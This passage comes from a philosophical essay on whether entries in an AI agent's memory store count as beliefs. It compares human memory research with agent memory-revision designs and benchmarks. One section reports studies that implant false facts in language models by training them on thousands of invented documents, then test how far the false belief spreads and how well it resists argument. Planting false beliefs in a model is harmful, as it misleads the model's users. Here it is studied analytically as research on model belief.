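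Weiskopf anticipated this. He answers that a broader use of "belief" explains less than the old one because it no longer lets us predict how people will respond to news. Clark makes the best case for the other side in replying to Terry Dartnall, who had objected that biological memory is active while text is "sterile". Clark grants that Otto's entries "won't shift and alter while stored away", but thinks it is enough that once Otto has read an entry, he reasons and acts from it as he would from a memory. An experimenter might lead a witness to misremember the colour of a car after an accident, but couldn't change what the witness had written in a note by the same means. The witness would still answer questions and draw conclusions from either the memory or the note.

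Clark is right about what happens after retrieval, but the argument from updating concerns what there is to retrieve. If someone tells Inga and Otto that the museum has gone, then asks each of them the way a week later, Inga will say not to bother, while Otto may open his notebook at page 10 and send the person to 53rd Street. It is therefore too strong to say that the two cases are similar for "all practical purposes". The similarity is close enough to explain one walk to a museum that hasn't moved, and a document about something that never changes, such as the clinic's founding date, would lose little by being inert.

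Another of Clark's arguments puts more pressure on the second premise. For many years, researchers commonly pictured the mind as working on stored text by fixed rules. Human memory might have turned out to be inert storage too, with all its apparent changes happening during recall. Nobody who accepted this picture concluded that people didn't think. If memory were like that, Inga's belief about 53rd Street might also stay unchanged until she next had reason to recall it, and a strict requirement of change during storage would count against her as well as Otto. Weiskopf's argument therefore works only if learning one thing alters what a person has stored in memory about another.

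## Whether human memory meets the same requirement

People are not thinking about most of their beliefs at any given moment. One objection is therefore that a requirement excluding unretrieved documents may also exclude most human beliefs.

If a belief must currently be interacting with other beliefs, stored human memories certainly fail the requirement. Whether they meet the other versions depends on how memory works. If people often fail to recall what they know when it matters, they may do no better than an agent at reliable retrieval. And if human memories are as inert as notebook entries, Weiskopf's premise that people's stored beliefs are updated is false.

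### A small active memory and a large inactive one

Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, criticised philosophers for idealising memory. W. V. Quine, for example, had compared a person's beliefs to a field of force, in which a conflict with experience at the edge leads to readjustments in the interior. Cherniak replied that people often fail to make these readjustments, and that a model psychologists had used for at least a century explains why.

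The model divides memory into short-term and long-term memory. Short-term memory holds about six items, such as randomly chosen words, and each lasts less than half a minute unless the person repeats it. Long-term memory has no practical limit. Only items in short-term memory can affect action, serve as premises or reveal an inconsistency. The person need not be conscious of these items, since someone can drive properly while absorbed in conversation. Everything else is in "cold storage" until the person recalls it, which means copying it into short-term memory and leaving the original in place.

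An agent uses its store in much the same way. Its context window corresponds to short-term memory, and two beliefs in long-term memory cannot combine while they stay there, just as D1 and D2 cannot combine while they stay in the store. If anything, the agent can work with more at once, because a context window can hold many pages.

Cherniak gives several examples of connections that people miss:

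- Jones proves that $a = b$ at one stage of a long derivation and that $b = c$ at another. He would agree to either if asked. But when he wonders whether $a = c$, he can't find out, because he isn't thinking of both results.
- Smith wants to know whether a petrol tank is empty, so he holds a lit match near it and looks inside. He knows that flames ignite petrol and that his match has a flame. Cherniak suggests that he has filed the first belief under ways of starting fires and the second under sources of light, and that he searched only the second category because he needed light.
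- At least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in cultures of bacteria, and that a clear spot means bacteria are not growing there. They did not consider that moulds might release something that stops bacteria. The first fact seems to have belonged with practical advice about contamination, and the second with theory.

Cherniak argues that Smith still believed his match had a flame, even at the moment he failed to recall it. People constantly act on a belief, overlook it and then act on it again. If every lapse meant that the belief had gone, we would have to say that Smith kept changing his mind about matches. It makes more sense to say that he had one lasting belief and sometimes failed to recall it. Cherniak thinks that denying Smith had the belief comes from assuming that believers draw every useful conclusion,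 which nobody with limited time and memory could do.

The microbiologists are a difficult case for anyone who denies that the agent believes D2. They used what they knew about moulds when they wanted clean cultures, but for years they did not use it when thinking about how to stop bacteria. The agent likewise retrieves D2 only in some contexts. A defender of the reliable retrieval reading can reply that it covers only connections the subject would see with both pieces of information in mind. The step from clear spots to an antibacterial substance may not have been obvious, whereas anyone who read D1 and D2 together would see the problem.

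That reply doesn't help with Smith, who would surely have seen the danger. But Smith lapsed only once, and used matches sensibly on other days. A person can evidently hold a belief despite sometimes failing to make the relevant connection, even with fatal results, if they recall the belief in most situations that call for it. Whether D2 meets this standard depends on how much of the clinic's business concerns fridges and how much concerns deliveries and collections.

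Cherniak also sets a lower limit. If items came to mind at random, with no relation to the person's goals or current thoughts, the person's actions would make so little sense in light of the supposed beliefs that the person would have no beliefs. A search by similarity does much better than chance, so the clinic's store as a whole is above this limit. But Cherniak adds that a memory can also fail if too many items that are relevant to one another are stored in different places. D1 and D2 are separated in this way, and a store with enough pairs like them would risk failing for this reason.

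### Imperfect integration in ordinary belief

People can fail to combine information even when they aren't being careless. Marley-Payne describes Maya, who finds her way around Brussels by consulting a mental image of its streets. She trusts the image and uses it deliberately, but she can't put much of it into words. If she takes a course in urban studies, she may learn what percentage of the city is green space and have no way of adding this to the image. She would then have two bodies of information about the same city and hardly be able to combine them.

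His E-N-Y puzzle also applies to inference. Someone who can't think of "deny" may easily produce "many", "tiny", "pony" and "puny", and can spell "deny" if asked. They have all the information they need to conclude that each of the five vowels can come before N-Y at the end of a four-letter word, but they can't draw that conclusion.

Marley-Payne doubts that people who fail to connect these pieces of information are simply performing below their capacity, with nothing in the structure of the mind keeping the pieces apart. If the mind consists largely of separate modules, as some philosophers argue, a requirement about its structure could leave people with no beliefs. Anyone who does excuse human failures in this way should also excuse the agent's, because nothing in the structure of the clinic's agent prevents a search from returning D2 along with D1.

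In an exchange with the philosopher Keith Frankish, Marley-Payne also argues that people can reason with effort only about what is in working memory, and that automatic processes determine what they recall into it. A person is therefore in much the same position as a model whose software runs a search before the model begins to reason.

### Beliefs in separate fragments

Cherniak only outlined the divisions in memory. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, develop the idea into a hypothesis about how the mind stores beliefs. They oppose a view they call the Web, which holds that all of a person's beliefs are in one database, that all guide reasoning at once, and that when one changes, the others adjust to remain consistent with it.

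On their alternative, people store beliefs in separate fragments, and a situation can activate one fragment without the others. For example, if you learn a new word in a café, you may store it in a fragment for that café and recall it faster when something reminds you of the place. People normally update one fragment at a time, and several fragments may contain copies of the same belief. An inconsistency sets off a revision if it is within one fragment, but not necessarily if it is between two.

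Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked the same questions again without warning. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be more accurate than either guess alone, and the benefit was greater when the guesses were three weeks apart. If people had used everything they knew the first time, a second guess should only have added noise, so they apparently drew on somewhat different information for each guess.

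Bendaña and Mandelbaum also use conditioning as evidence. A dog that has learned to expect food when a bell rings can unlearn this in a different place, and then salivate at the bell again when it returns to the first place. Such responses can come back even after 160 trials of unlearning. Conditioning is weaker evidence about belief, because a conditioned response may be more like the aversion of Evans's rat than like a premise. Bendaña and Mandelbaum tell readers who prefer a stricter use of "belief" to substitute "information". That is reasonable for a theory of storage, but some of their evidence may then concern states that Stich would not have called beliefs.

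They see no important difference between having two databases but being able to use only one at a time, and having one database but being able to use only half of it. By that standard, the clinic's single store is also fragmented, since its search seldom returns D1 and D2 together.

If people do store beliefs in fragments, requiring all their beliefs to interact all the time is a mistake. People can still meet Stich's condition, because it concerns what a belief can combine with, and two beliefs in different fragments can combine when something activates both. Bendaña and Mandelbaum speculate that when two active fragments conflict, the mind merges them and deletes or sets aside the weaker belief. They don't claim to have proved any of this, and they suspect that the truth is somewhere between the Web and their own view.

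### Corrections that only partly work

The warehouse-fire experiments test whether people stop using stored information once they learn that it is false. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, gave 64 students a booklet of 13 short messages about a fire. Two groups read in the fifth message that a closet had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. Both later read a correction saying that the closet had been empty, one group in the next message and the other in the twelfth. A control group read that the closet was empty and never read about paint or gas.

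After ten minutes on an unrelated task, the students answered ten questions about the facts and ten that called for inferences, such as why the fire was particularly intense.

| Group | Inferences that fitted careless storage (average) | References to paint or gas (average) | Students who recalled the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate correction | 4.0 | 3.5 | 90.9% |
| Delayed correction | 3.5 | 2.7 | 100% |
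| Control | 1.3 | 1.0 | Not applicable |

Forgetting the correction can't explain these results, because the pattern was the same when Johnson and Seifert left out the students who did not recall it. They also doubt that the students were simply repeating conclusions they had drawn before the correction, since the immediate group had almost no time to draw any. These students seem to have used the paint and gas to draw conclusions after learning that the closet had been empty. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

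Bendaña and Mandelbaum discuss a fuller version of the study, published in 1994, in which 90% of those who saw the correction still mentioned the materials. They conclude that the participants believed both the original report and the correction, and that the question determined which belief they used. Their conclusion assumes that relying on information in an inference is enough for believing it. But some of the questions were only about possible causes, and a student who answers "gas cylinders" to one of these may be offering a guess that fits the story.

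Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, repeated the 1994 experiment with 44 French speakers and confirmed the effect. They also describe a 2019 study in which the control group read a correction that mentioned the paint and gas, but not the false report. This group referred to the materials as often as people who had read both. Mentioning paint and gas may therefore produce part of the effect, even in readers who never believed they were there.

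Corrections do have some effect. In *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2018), 78 people read the warehouse story online, and those who read a correction referred to the paint and gas significantly less than those who did not. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*. Corrections did not entirely remove the influence of misinformation, but the average remaining effect was very small ($r = -0.05$). That is equivalent to about a tenth of a standard deviation, compared with about one and a half in the first of the 1994 experiments.

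Walter and Tukachinsky report that corrections were less effective when people had met the false claim several times or when time had passed before the correction. Researchers disagree about whether corrections work at all for misinformation about science. An analysis of 75 studies found an average benefit of $d = 0.11$, too small to distinguish from zero, but Butler, DeGutis and colleagues dispute that conclusion in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025).

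Human memory is thus somewhere between the Web and Otto's notebook. If the Web were right, the students would have stopped reasoning from the paint and gas once they accepted the correction, whereas a notebook entry would not have changed.

### Connecting memories before anyone asks

Weiskopf's premise also implies that people connect new information with what they already know. Psychologists study this by teaching people overlapping pairs. In an experiment by Shing, Finke and colleagues (*Integrating across memory episodes*, 2019), participants learned to associate an object with a face (A-B) and the same face with another object (B-C). The researchers then tested whether participants could connect the two objects (A-C), which they had never seen together. Young adults did this more accurately than teenagers or children.

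The clinic's agent had the same kind of task, with Dock Street as the item that D1 and D2 share.

A person can get the answer right in two ways. They might remember A while learning B-C and connect it with C at once, or they might store the two pairs separately and combine them only when someone asks. A passive store, whose documents stay the same until someone edits them, allows only the second way.

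A correct answer can't show which of these happened, so researchers also look at brain activity during learning. *EPS mid-career prize 2018* summarises studies in which growing activity in the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, predicted how well people later made such inferences. *Interference between overlapping memories is predicted by neural states during learning* reports that old memories sometimes spontaneously became active again while people were learning new pairs that overlapped with them. The more this happened, the stronger the signs that people had integrated the two memories.

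These results are good evidence that people make some connections early, but they are correlations. People who showed more activity may simply have learned the pairs better, which would also make the pairs easier to combine later. The hippocampus is also more active when people successfully retrieve an inferred connection, so some of the inference may happen during the test.

People don't always connect overlapping memories, either. *Learning-related representational changes reveal dissociable integration and separation signatures* examines when the brain integrates related memories and when it keeps them separate. Signs of integration can appear after a person has seen the first pair only once, but they don't always. In *The effects of episodic context on memory integration*, people made more accurate inferences when they had learned the overlapping pairs in the same context rather than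 in different ones. Bendaña and Mandelbaum would expect this if a change of context tends to open a new fragment. But people answered about equally fast in both conditions, so the study gives little reason to think that a shared context had led them to draw the inference before they were asked.

Some connections may form after learning. *Integration of overlapping sequences emerges with consolidation* links integration to consolidation, in which the brain stabilises memories over time. Of the experiments, this one comes closest to Weiskopf's claim that beliefs change even in storage. However, the participants learned sequences of objects, which are much simpler than beliefs about where a clinic keeps its vaccines.

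### How human memory differs from a passive store

By Stich's and Evans's requirement, human memory and a passive store differ only in degree. Information in either can contribute to many conclusions and actions once it is recalled or retrieved, but sometimes this doesn't happen when it matters. A person with a poorly organised memory might do worse on some subjects than an agent with good search.

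The larger difference is what happens when new information arrives. *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation* describes a theory in which new information automatically reactivates what a person already has in memory, whether or not that memory is correct, and the old and the new become connected by being active together. Adding D2 to the clinic's store does not retrieve D1.

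The difference so far is in how often related items come together, but in people, bringing memories together can also change them. Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe an experiment in which Almut Hupbach and colleagues had people learn a list of 20 everyday objects and, later, a second list. Some were reminded of the first list before they learned the second. When recalling the first list, these people wrongly included many objects from the second, but they did not make the opposite mistake. The reminder had apparently made their memory of the first list open to change.

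Beliefs can change in this way too. The psychologist William McGuire proposed that merely asking people to state logically related beliefs makes those beliefs more consistent, which he called the Socratic effect. According to Cherniak, this happens because the questions bring the beliefs into short-term memory, where people can compare them.

In a passive store, a search could return D1 and D2 together a hundred times without changing either. Unless the agent saved its conclusion, it would have to notice the danger again each time. So retrieving documents more often would not be enough to make the store work like human memory.

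This is still not a difference in kind between memories and documents. It exists because the clinic's software saves nothing after the agent reads a document, and a programmer could change that. Human memory may also be less active than Weiskopf's phrase "even in storage" suggests. Cherniak notes that some psychologists who think stored memories change also think the changes happen in a limited working memory. If they are right, a person's beliefs may change only when something brings them into use.

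Weiskopf could accept this, because his argument requires only that learning something ordinarily brings related beliefs into use and revises them. The experiments support that claim, with many exceptions, but it is false of the clinic's store. An agent that saved its conclusion about the vaccines at Dock Street would be more like a person in this respect, although someone would have to correct that entry too once the refrigeration was working again.

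## What happens to related memories when an AI agent learns something new

When D2 enters the clinic's store, the other documents don't change. Many agents have software that compares new entries with old ones and changes the old ones, and the clinic's programmer could have included it. Weiskopf thinks roughly the same thing happens among a person's beliefs. How far such an agent meets his requirement, or Stich's and Evans's, depends on when the software makes the comparison and how often it finds the right entries.

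### When one entry can affect another

| Design | When entries can affect one another | What happens when D3 arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only | Never | D3 joins D1, and both stay |
| Checks at retrieval | After a search, before the model answers | Nothing, until a search returns both and the software discards or flags D1 |
| Write-time revision | When a new entry arrives | The software looks for entries like D1 and rewrites or retires them |
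| Background consolidation | On a schedule, such as every night | Both stay until the next run, which may merge them |

In an append-only store, the model can still combine two entries that a search has returned, but this leaves the entries as they were.

Replacing old values helps a lot when an update is simple. *TEPA (2026)* compares several designs on 300 queries about facts that change partway through a list. Answers were right 58.3% of the time with an append-only store and 89.0% of the time with a store that kept only the latest value of each fact. But the software can only replace a value if it detects that two entries are about the same fact. That is easy with D1 and D3, which differ only in the address, but D2 doesn't give a new value for anything in D1.

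The newer entry may also be the wrong one. If a clerk typed "Hill Road" by mistake, overwriting D1 would destroy the correct address and the evidence that something was wrong. *StateFuse (2026)* describes a store that keeps conflicting values side by side. On 282 questions about conflicting facts, it was as accurate as a store that kept only the latest value (both scored 97.5%), but it could also show the agent the conflict. In a simulated task, an agent that could see the conflict and decline to act was safer than one whose store had already selected one value.

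Consolidation can turn particular records into general ones. In Du's example, a user corrects an agent's date format three times, and the agent's software replaces the three records with a single record of the user's preference for day before month. Du considers this step poorly developed because it usually relies on hand-written rules or a language model's periodic summaries, both of which are fragile. Repeated summarising also tends to lose rare details. An instruction never to call a company's main database directly might survive the first summary and be gone by the third. D2 could be lost this way, since the clinic recorded it once and seldom uses it.

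### Write-time revision step by step

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype called CUPMem, which revises what an assistant has stored about its user. Suppose the user once said they cycle to work every day, and now mentions they broke a leg playing basketball.

1. The software extracts the news. A language model picks out whatever bears on the user's present circumstances and files it under a heading. The designers fixed the headings in advance. There are ten broad areas, such as "health and mobility" and "routine and transport", each with several narrower slots. The broken leg goes under health and mobility.

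2. The software updates that slot. The model compares the news with existing entries there and decides whether to add an entry, refine one, replace one or do nothing.

3. The software looks for entries elsewhere that the news might affect. The model uses common sense to predict which other areas could change. A leg injury is likely to affect transport, so the entry about cycling becomes a candidate. A limited search of the whole store provides some protection if the prediction misses something.

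4. A language model judges each candidate. If an old entry no longer holds, the software marks it as stale but keeps it as history. Sometimes the old entry is unsafe to rely on and nothing has replaced it. The user presumably isn't cycling, for example, but hasn't said how they now get to work. The software then marks the current state as unknown.

5. When the user asks a question, the software checks what the question takes for granted. A request for a scenic cycling route to the office presupposes the stale entry, so the software blocks that assumption and has the model answer from entries that are still active.

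The clinic's agent lacks the third step, which selects old entries by what new information might imply for them. Its search uses resemblance instead. With suitable headings for buildings and equipment, similar software might find D1 when D2 arrived and add to it that Dock Street has had no refrigeration since March. The nurse's question would then retrieve the warning along with the address, even though D2 itself would score as poorly as before.

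But CUPMem can only predict effects within its headings, which cover a user's personal life. Other systems don't use headings. They search for the few old entries most similar to each new one and compare them with it. *StaleBench (2026)* shows that accuracy depends on this search. When the model GLM-4.6 decided what to rewrite or delete, an agent answered 98.0% of questions correctly, but only 81.3% when new entries used a short form of a name that older entries gave in full. The outdated entry was often not among the five that the search returned, so the software never compared the new entry with it.

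Deletion can also erase a fact entirely. In the same tests, GLM-4.6 removed every version of 1.3% of the facts, and a smaller model wrongly deleted more. Shi, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Memories Are Equal*, avoid this by storing the revised text of an entry alongside the original.

### Truth maintenance systems

An older approach makes it unnecessary to search for affected entries at all, by recording in advance what each one depends on. Jon Doyle described such a program, a truth maintenance system, in 1979. Each belief in it has a list of justifications. The program labels the belief "in" if at least one justification holds, and "out" if none does. Suppose the clinic's agent had stored:

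- R: Dock Street has working refrigeration.
- I: Dock Street can accept insulin deliveries. (Justification: R.)
- F: Friday's insulin order should go to Dock Street. (Justification: I.)

When D2 arrives, R goes out. I then loses its only justification and goes out, and so does F, even though F and D2 have little wording in common. If the clinic also had a portable fridge at Dock Street, I would have a second justification, and both I and F would stay in.

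The system can also withdraw what the agent has saved. If the agent had saved a warning about the vaccines at Dock Street, the system would withdraw it once someone repaired the refrigeration, because the warning depends on D2.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply this idea to agents and explain how it differs from a later version by Johan de Kleer. De Kleer's system labels each belief with the sets of assumptions it depends on, so it can track several conflicting possibilities at once. It could work out what follows if the stock is at Dock Street and what follows if it is at Hill Road, without first choosing between D1 and D3. The system built by Wang, Liu and colleagues also keeps superseded entries, since an old address is still the right answer to a question about last year.

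They tested it on 300 questions, using dependencies supplied by human annotators. When they switched off the step that passes changes to dependent entries, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11. That difference is too small to rule out chance. The model often had the new evidence in its context and may have inferred the consequences itself.

In practice, a note saying that Dock Street takes insulin won't usually list the premises it depends on. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) has a language model extract these dependencies from conversations, and *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a test for each suspected dependency. Its system, StateGraph, has a model judge whether one entry would still hold if another were no longer true and everything else stayed the same. This separates entries that depend on one another from entries that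 only share a topic. When the researchers removed the test, the share of entries the system wrongly retired rose from 5.2% to 19.0%.

They compared StateGraph with their own version of CUPMem on 50 cases they had written, running both on DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Scores run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed entries and false alarms. StateGraph scored 82.7 and CUPMem 75.8 on entries one step removed from the news, and 75.1 and 49.1 on entries three or more steps away. Only ten cases were of the last kind, and StateGraph's initial search found just 62.5% of the true dependencies. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a system that reconsiders only the entries the news seems to affect will tend to miss those at the end of longer chains of dependencies.

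No system could make every appropriate change in a large memory store. Almeida and Casals (2026) note in *From Doyle to AGM* that exact revision is computationally intractable in the worst case under the formal theory of belief revision that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson developed in the 1980s. This is another reason not to make complete integration a condition of belief.

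### The STALE experiments

Chao and colleagues also built a 400-scenario test of whether assistants notice that old information no longer holds. In each scenario, a user says something and later implies, but doesn't state, that it is out of date. The two remarks appear in separate conversations, among 50 that are mostly irrelevant and total about 150,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

In half of the scenarios, both remarks concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities at a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute affects another, as when the broken leg ends cycling. The D2 problem belongs to this second group.

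Each scenario comes with three questions, for a total of 1,200:

- A direct question asks whether the old information is still true: "does the user still commute to the office by bike?"
- A question with an outdated premise takes the old information for granted, such as a request for a new cycling route to work.
- An everyday request mentions neither remark but depends on the new one, such as asking for the best way to get to a meeting at the office.

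The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the systems.

| Conflict and question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o-mini | LightMem, using GPT-4o-mini | CUPMem, using GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same attribute: direct | 92.0 | 76.0 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 52.5 | 91.0 |
| Same attribute: outdated premise | 30.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 78.0 |
| Same attribute: everyday request | 71.0 | 39.0 | 29.0 | 11.0 | 23.5 | 32.0 |
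| Spreading: direct | 69.0 | 42.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 21.5 | 89.0 |
| Spreading: outdated premise | 14.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 75.0 |
| Spreading: everyday request | 55.0 | 23.0 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 43.0 |
| Overall | 55.2 | 31.3 | 15.7 | 8.7 | 17.8 | 68.0 |

Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the plain models, did worse on spreading conflicts for every type of question. Models had the most trouble with questions that assumed outdated information. When asked directly, Qwen3.5-27B identified same-attribute information as outdated in 76% of cases, but it accepted the outdated premise in nearly all of them.

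Retrieval can't explain these errors, because the plain models had no store to search. Most had the full history in their context window. For the two with smaller windows, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers cut some irrelevant conversations but kept both remarks. So a model can have two related pieces of information in its context window and still fail to connect them. This makes Cherniak's comparison with short-term memory imperfect, since a person can hardly overlook one of six items they have in mind, while a model can overlook a sentence in a text the length of a novel.

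Chao and colleagues looked for signs of when the connection happens by measuring attention in two Qwen models. Attention is how strongly the processing of one part of a text draws on another. The models drew on both relevant conversations when processing the question, but drew very little on the earlier conversation when processing the later one. If the models connected the two at all, they seem to have done so only once there was a question to answer. People, by contrast, sometimes reactivate an old memory while learning something related. Attention is only indirect evidence of what a model is doing, though, and the researchers don't claim that it explains the errors.

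Adding a memory store did not reliably help. Of five existing memory frameworks, all using GPT-4o-mini, only LightMem beat the plain model, and the others scored between 5.1% and 8.3%. LightMem compares new entries with old ones. In 60.5% of cases, the outdated entry was among the three it recalled when the new remark arrived, but it marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing changes. It then retrieved the new remark for more than two thirds of the questions and often still gave the wrong answer. Even when it had retrieved the new remark, 78.6% of its answers to everyday requests were wrong.

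One user had moved from Seattle to Austin. LightMem's model correctly answered that the user had moved, but when a question assumed that the user was still in Seattle, the model gave advice about Seattle neighbourhoods. Its error resembles that of the students who remembered that the closet was empty but still blamed the gas cylinders.

CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, and it did as well on spreading conflicts as on other conflicts. It was weaker on everyday requests, where Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better without any store. Marking an entry as stale evidently stops a model from relying on it, but doesn't ensure that the model plans around its replacement. CUPMem and the test also have the same designers. They wrote CUPMem's headings independently of the topic list they used to generate the scenarios, but both cover ordinary personal circumstances, so CUPMem might do worse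 on a clinic's records.

Later results with other models are mixed. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted the spreading conflicts to test a check at retrieval, in which software reviews an agent's memories when the agent returns to a task that others have since changed. With Gemini 3 Flash, accuracy was 88.8% with the check and 70.3% with the best alternative. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, it was 54.4% with the check and 26.9% with the best alternative. On a smaller set of cases with Qwen3.5-122B, the check scored 58.9% and CUPMem 80.6%, though CUPMem processed about four times as many tokens. Wang and colleagues tested their own method, StateGraph, on STALE with DeepSeek-v4-Flash. It scored 52.0%, and their version of CUPMem scored 51.7%.

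### An outdated fact beside its correction

A model that misses a sentence among 150,000 tokens may have too much to read. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) removed that difficulty by giving models only four statements at a time. The statements came from a numbered list, and the instructions explained that later statements replace earlier ones. In one example, the list first gives Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and later gives Thomas Kyd, so the correct answer is Kyd.

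The researchers asked each of 74 questions twice. The first time, the model had the newest statement and three unrelated ones. The second time, the outdated statement replaced one of the unrelated ones.

| Model | Newest statement and three unrelated ones | Newest, outdated and two unrelated ones |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 87.8% |

The models gave 50 wrong answers in total, and every one was the outdated value. The clinic's agent would be in a similar situation if a search returned both D1 and D3. A weaker model might well send the nurse to the old address, even if it had the new one and a rule for which to prefer.

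However, the outdated statements often matched what the models had learned in training. For example, Beaumarchais did write *The Marriage of Figaro*. This knowledge can't explain the errors by itself, because the models could set it aside when they saw only the newest statement. But the outdated statement may have caused errors because it matched what the models already knew. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest testing this by reversing the order of the statements or using unfamiliar names. D1 would have no such support, because a model wouldn't have learned in training where the clinic keeps its vaccines.

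The statements came from MemoryAgentBench, which *TEPA* also used. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, found that some of its answer keys break its own rule that newer statements replace older ones. For example, one list replaces New Delhi with Grosseto as the capital of India, but the key still gives New Delhi. This probably didn't affect the four-statement experiment. Both models got every question right when the outdated statement was absent, so the keys for those questions must agree with the newest statements.

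Newer models also miss contradictions, at least in longer tasks. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted 73 conflicting figures in business documents and had agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 write reports on anything that looked wrong. Working alone, the agents read both conflicting figures in 50.2% of cases but flagged the conflict in only 16.2%. GPT-6 Luna read both figures in 59.6% of cases and flagged the conflict in 17.1%, whereas Claude Haiku 5.5 read both in only 21.2% but flagged the conflict in 15.8%, which suggests that it usually noticed a conflict when it had read both figures.

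Zhang and colleagues also had a lead agent divide the documents among several workers, each with its own context window. Together, the workers read more of the conflicting pairs than a single agent did (68.7%), but the final reports flagged fewer conflicts (13.2%). The team flagged more conflicts than a single agent on the same cases when one worker had read both figures (34.2% against 22.5%), but fewer when different workers had read them (10.0% against 18.9%). Workers often left one of the figures out of their summaries, and in those cases the lead agent never had both. Like D1 and D2, the two figures were both in the system but rarely in the same context window.

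None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which might do considerably better.

### Facts trained into the weights

Information in a model's weights needs no search, so it might be easier to integrate. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this by giving models false facts and examining how far the effects spread. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and compared three methods:

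- They stated the fact in the model's instructions, using the most convincing of 20 versions.
- They edited the weights directly, changing the parts that store a particular association.
- They trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true.

One of the false facts was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. The researchers asked for work that depended on the temperature, such as code for a smart oven, and asked about consequences, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries. They also asked for rough estimates several steps removed from the fact, such as a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

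Direct editing worked badly, often implanting one aspect of a fact without the rest. Changing the weights therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will integrate the fact. Both the instructions and the training documents led models to use most of the false facts in all three kinds of task. Models thus used a statement in the context window as a premise about as well as one in the weights.

The difference appeared when the models were challenged. Models that had the fact only in their instructions often abandoned it when told to reason from first principles, or when another model argued against it over four turns. Models that had learned it from documents usually kept it, except when it contradicted basic science. For example, a model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text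 that stated it.

These results are evidence that a model can use a trained fact as a premise, but they are harder to interpret because the training documents described a whole world in which the fact was true, including reasons for it and some of its consequences. A model that gives the expected answer about bakery safety may be repeating something it read. The estimates are better evidence of inference, because fewer documents probably covered topics so distantly related to the fact.

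Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to get the effect of training from a statement in the context window. The original Qwen3-8B would often go along with a false fact in its instructions, but it treated the fact as a report, nearly always mentioning where it came from. The researchers then trained the model on documents about various facts, with a statement of the relevant fact before each document. The rate at which the model acted on new facts without citing the instructions rose from 9% to 65% after training on 100 facts, and to 86% after 10,000.

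The same retrieved sentence, in the same place, can work more like a report or more like something the model already accepts, depending on how the model was trained. The retrained model's facts only partly resembled accepted ones, because it still abandoned them under pressure more readily than models trained on each fact separately. But those models became worse at telling real things from invented ones, so learning one false fact had changed their responses on unrelated matters.

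### Which designs meet which clauses

The requirement drawn from Stich and Evans has three parts: a belief can be used as a premise, can be revised in light of other beliefs, and can serve many goals. The choice of memory store makes little difference to the third, since any retrieved entry can help with whatever the agent is trying to do. How well it helps depends mostly on the model, as CUPMem's poor results on everyday requests suggest. The store designs differ more on the first two parts.

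| Where the information is | Can it serve as a premise? | Can other information change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only store | Only when a search returns it with the other premises | No, though a newer entry may outweigh it |
| Store with checks at retrieval | As above | Its influence can change, but the entry does not |
| Store with write-time revision | Also when a new entry arrives, if the software compares the two | Yes, if the software finds it |
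| Store with truth maintenance | As in the store it is added to | Yes, if the system has recorded what it depends on |
| Store with background consolidation | Also during each run, if the software compares the two | Yes, after a delay |
| Weights, after training on many documents | Usually, without a search | Only through further training |

Write-time revision comes closest to what Weiskopf describes. On the evidence so far, it reliably changes entries about the same fact but is much less reliable at changing entries that the new information affects only indirectly. An append-only store matches that description least, because nothing the agent learns changes an existing entry.

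The last row of the table is a problem for the view that weights hold beliefs and stores don't. Nothing a model concludes in a conversation changes its weights. If a user convinces it that it was wrong, the correction lasts only while it is in the context window, unless the agent saves it to a store. On a strict reading, facts in the weights would fail the revisability clause, as would documents in an append-only store. A more lenient reading would apply the clause to the whole agent, so that a fact counts as revisable if a saved correction reliably overrides it. But an outdated document would then also be revisable, provided that searches always returned its correction and the model followed it.

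Slocum and colleagues count resistance to argument as a sign of deep belief, but a state that no argument could change would fail the revisability clause. Their four-turn debates can't distinguish such a state from a revisable belief, since a person who knew how to bake a cake would also hold firm for that long.

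## Whether contradictory documents are contradictory beliefs

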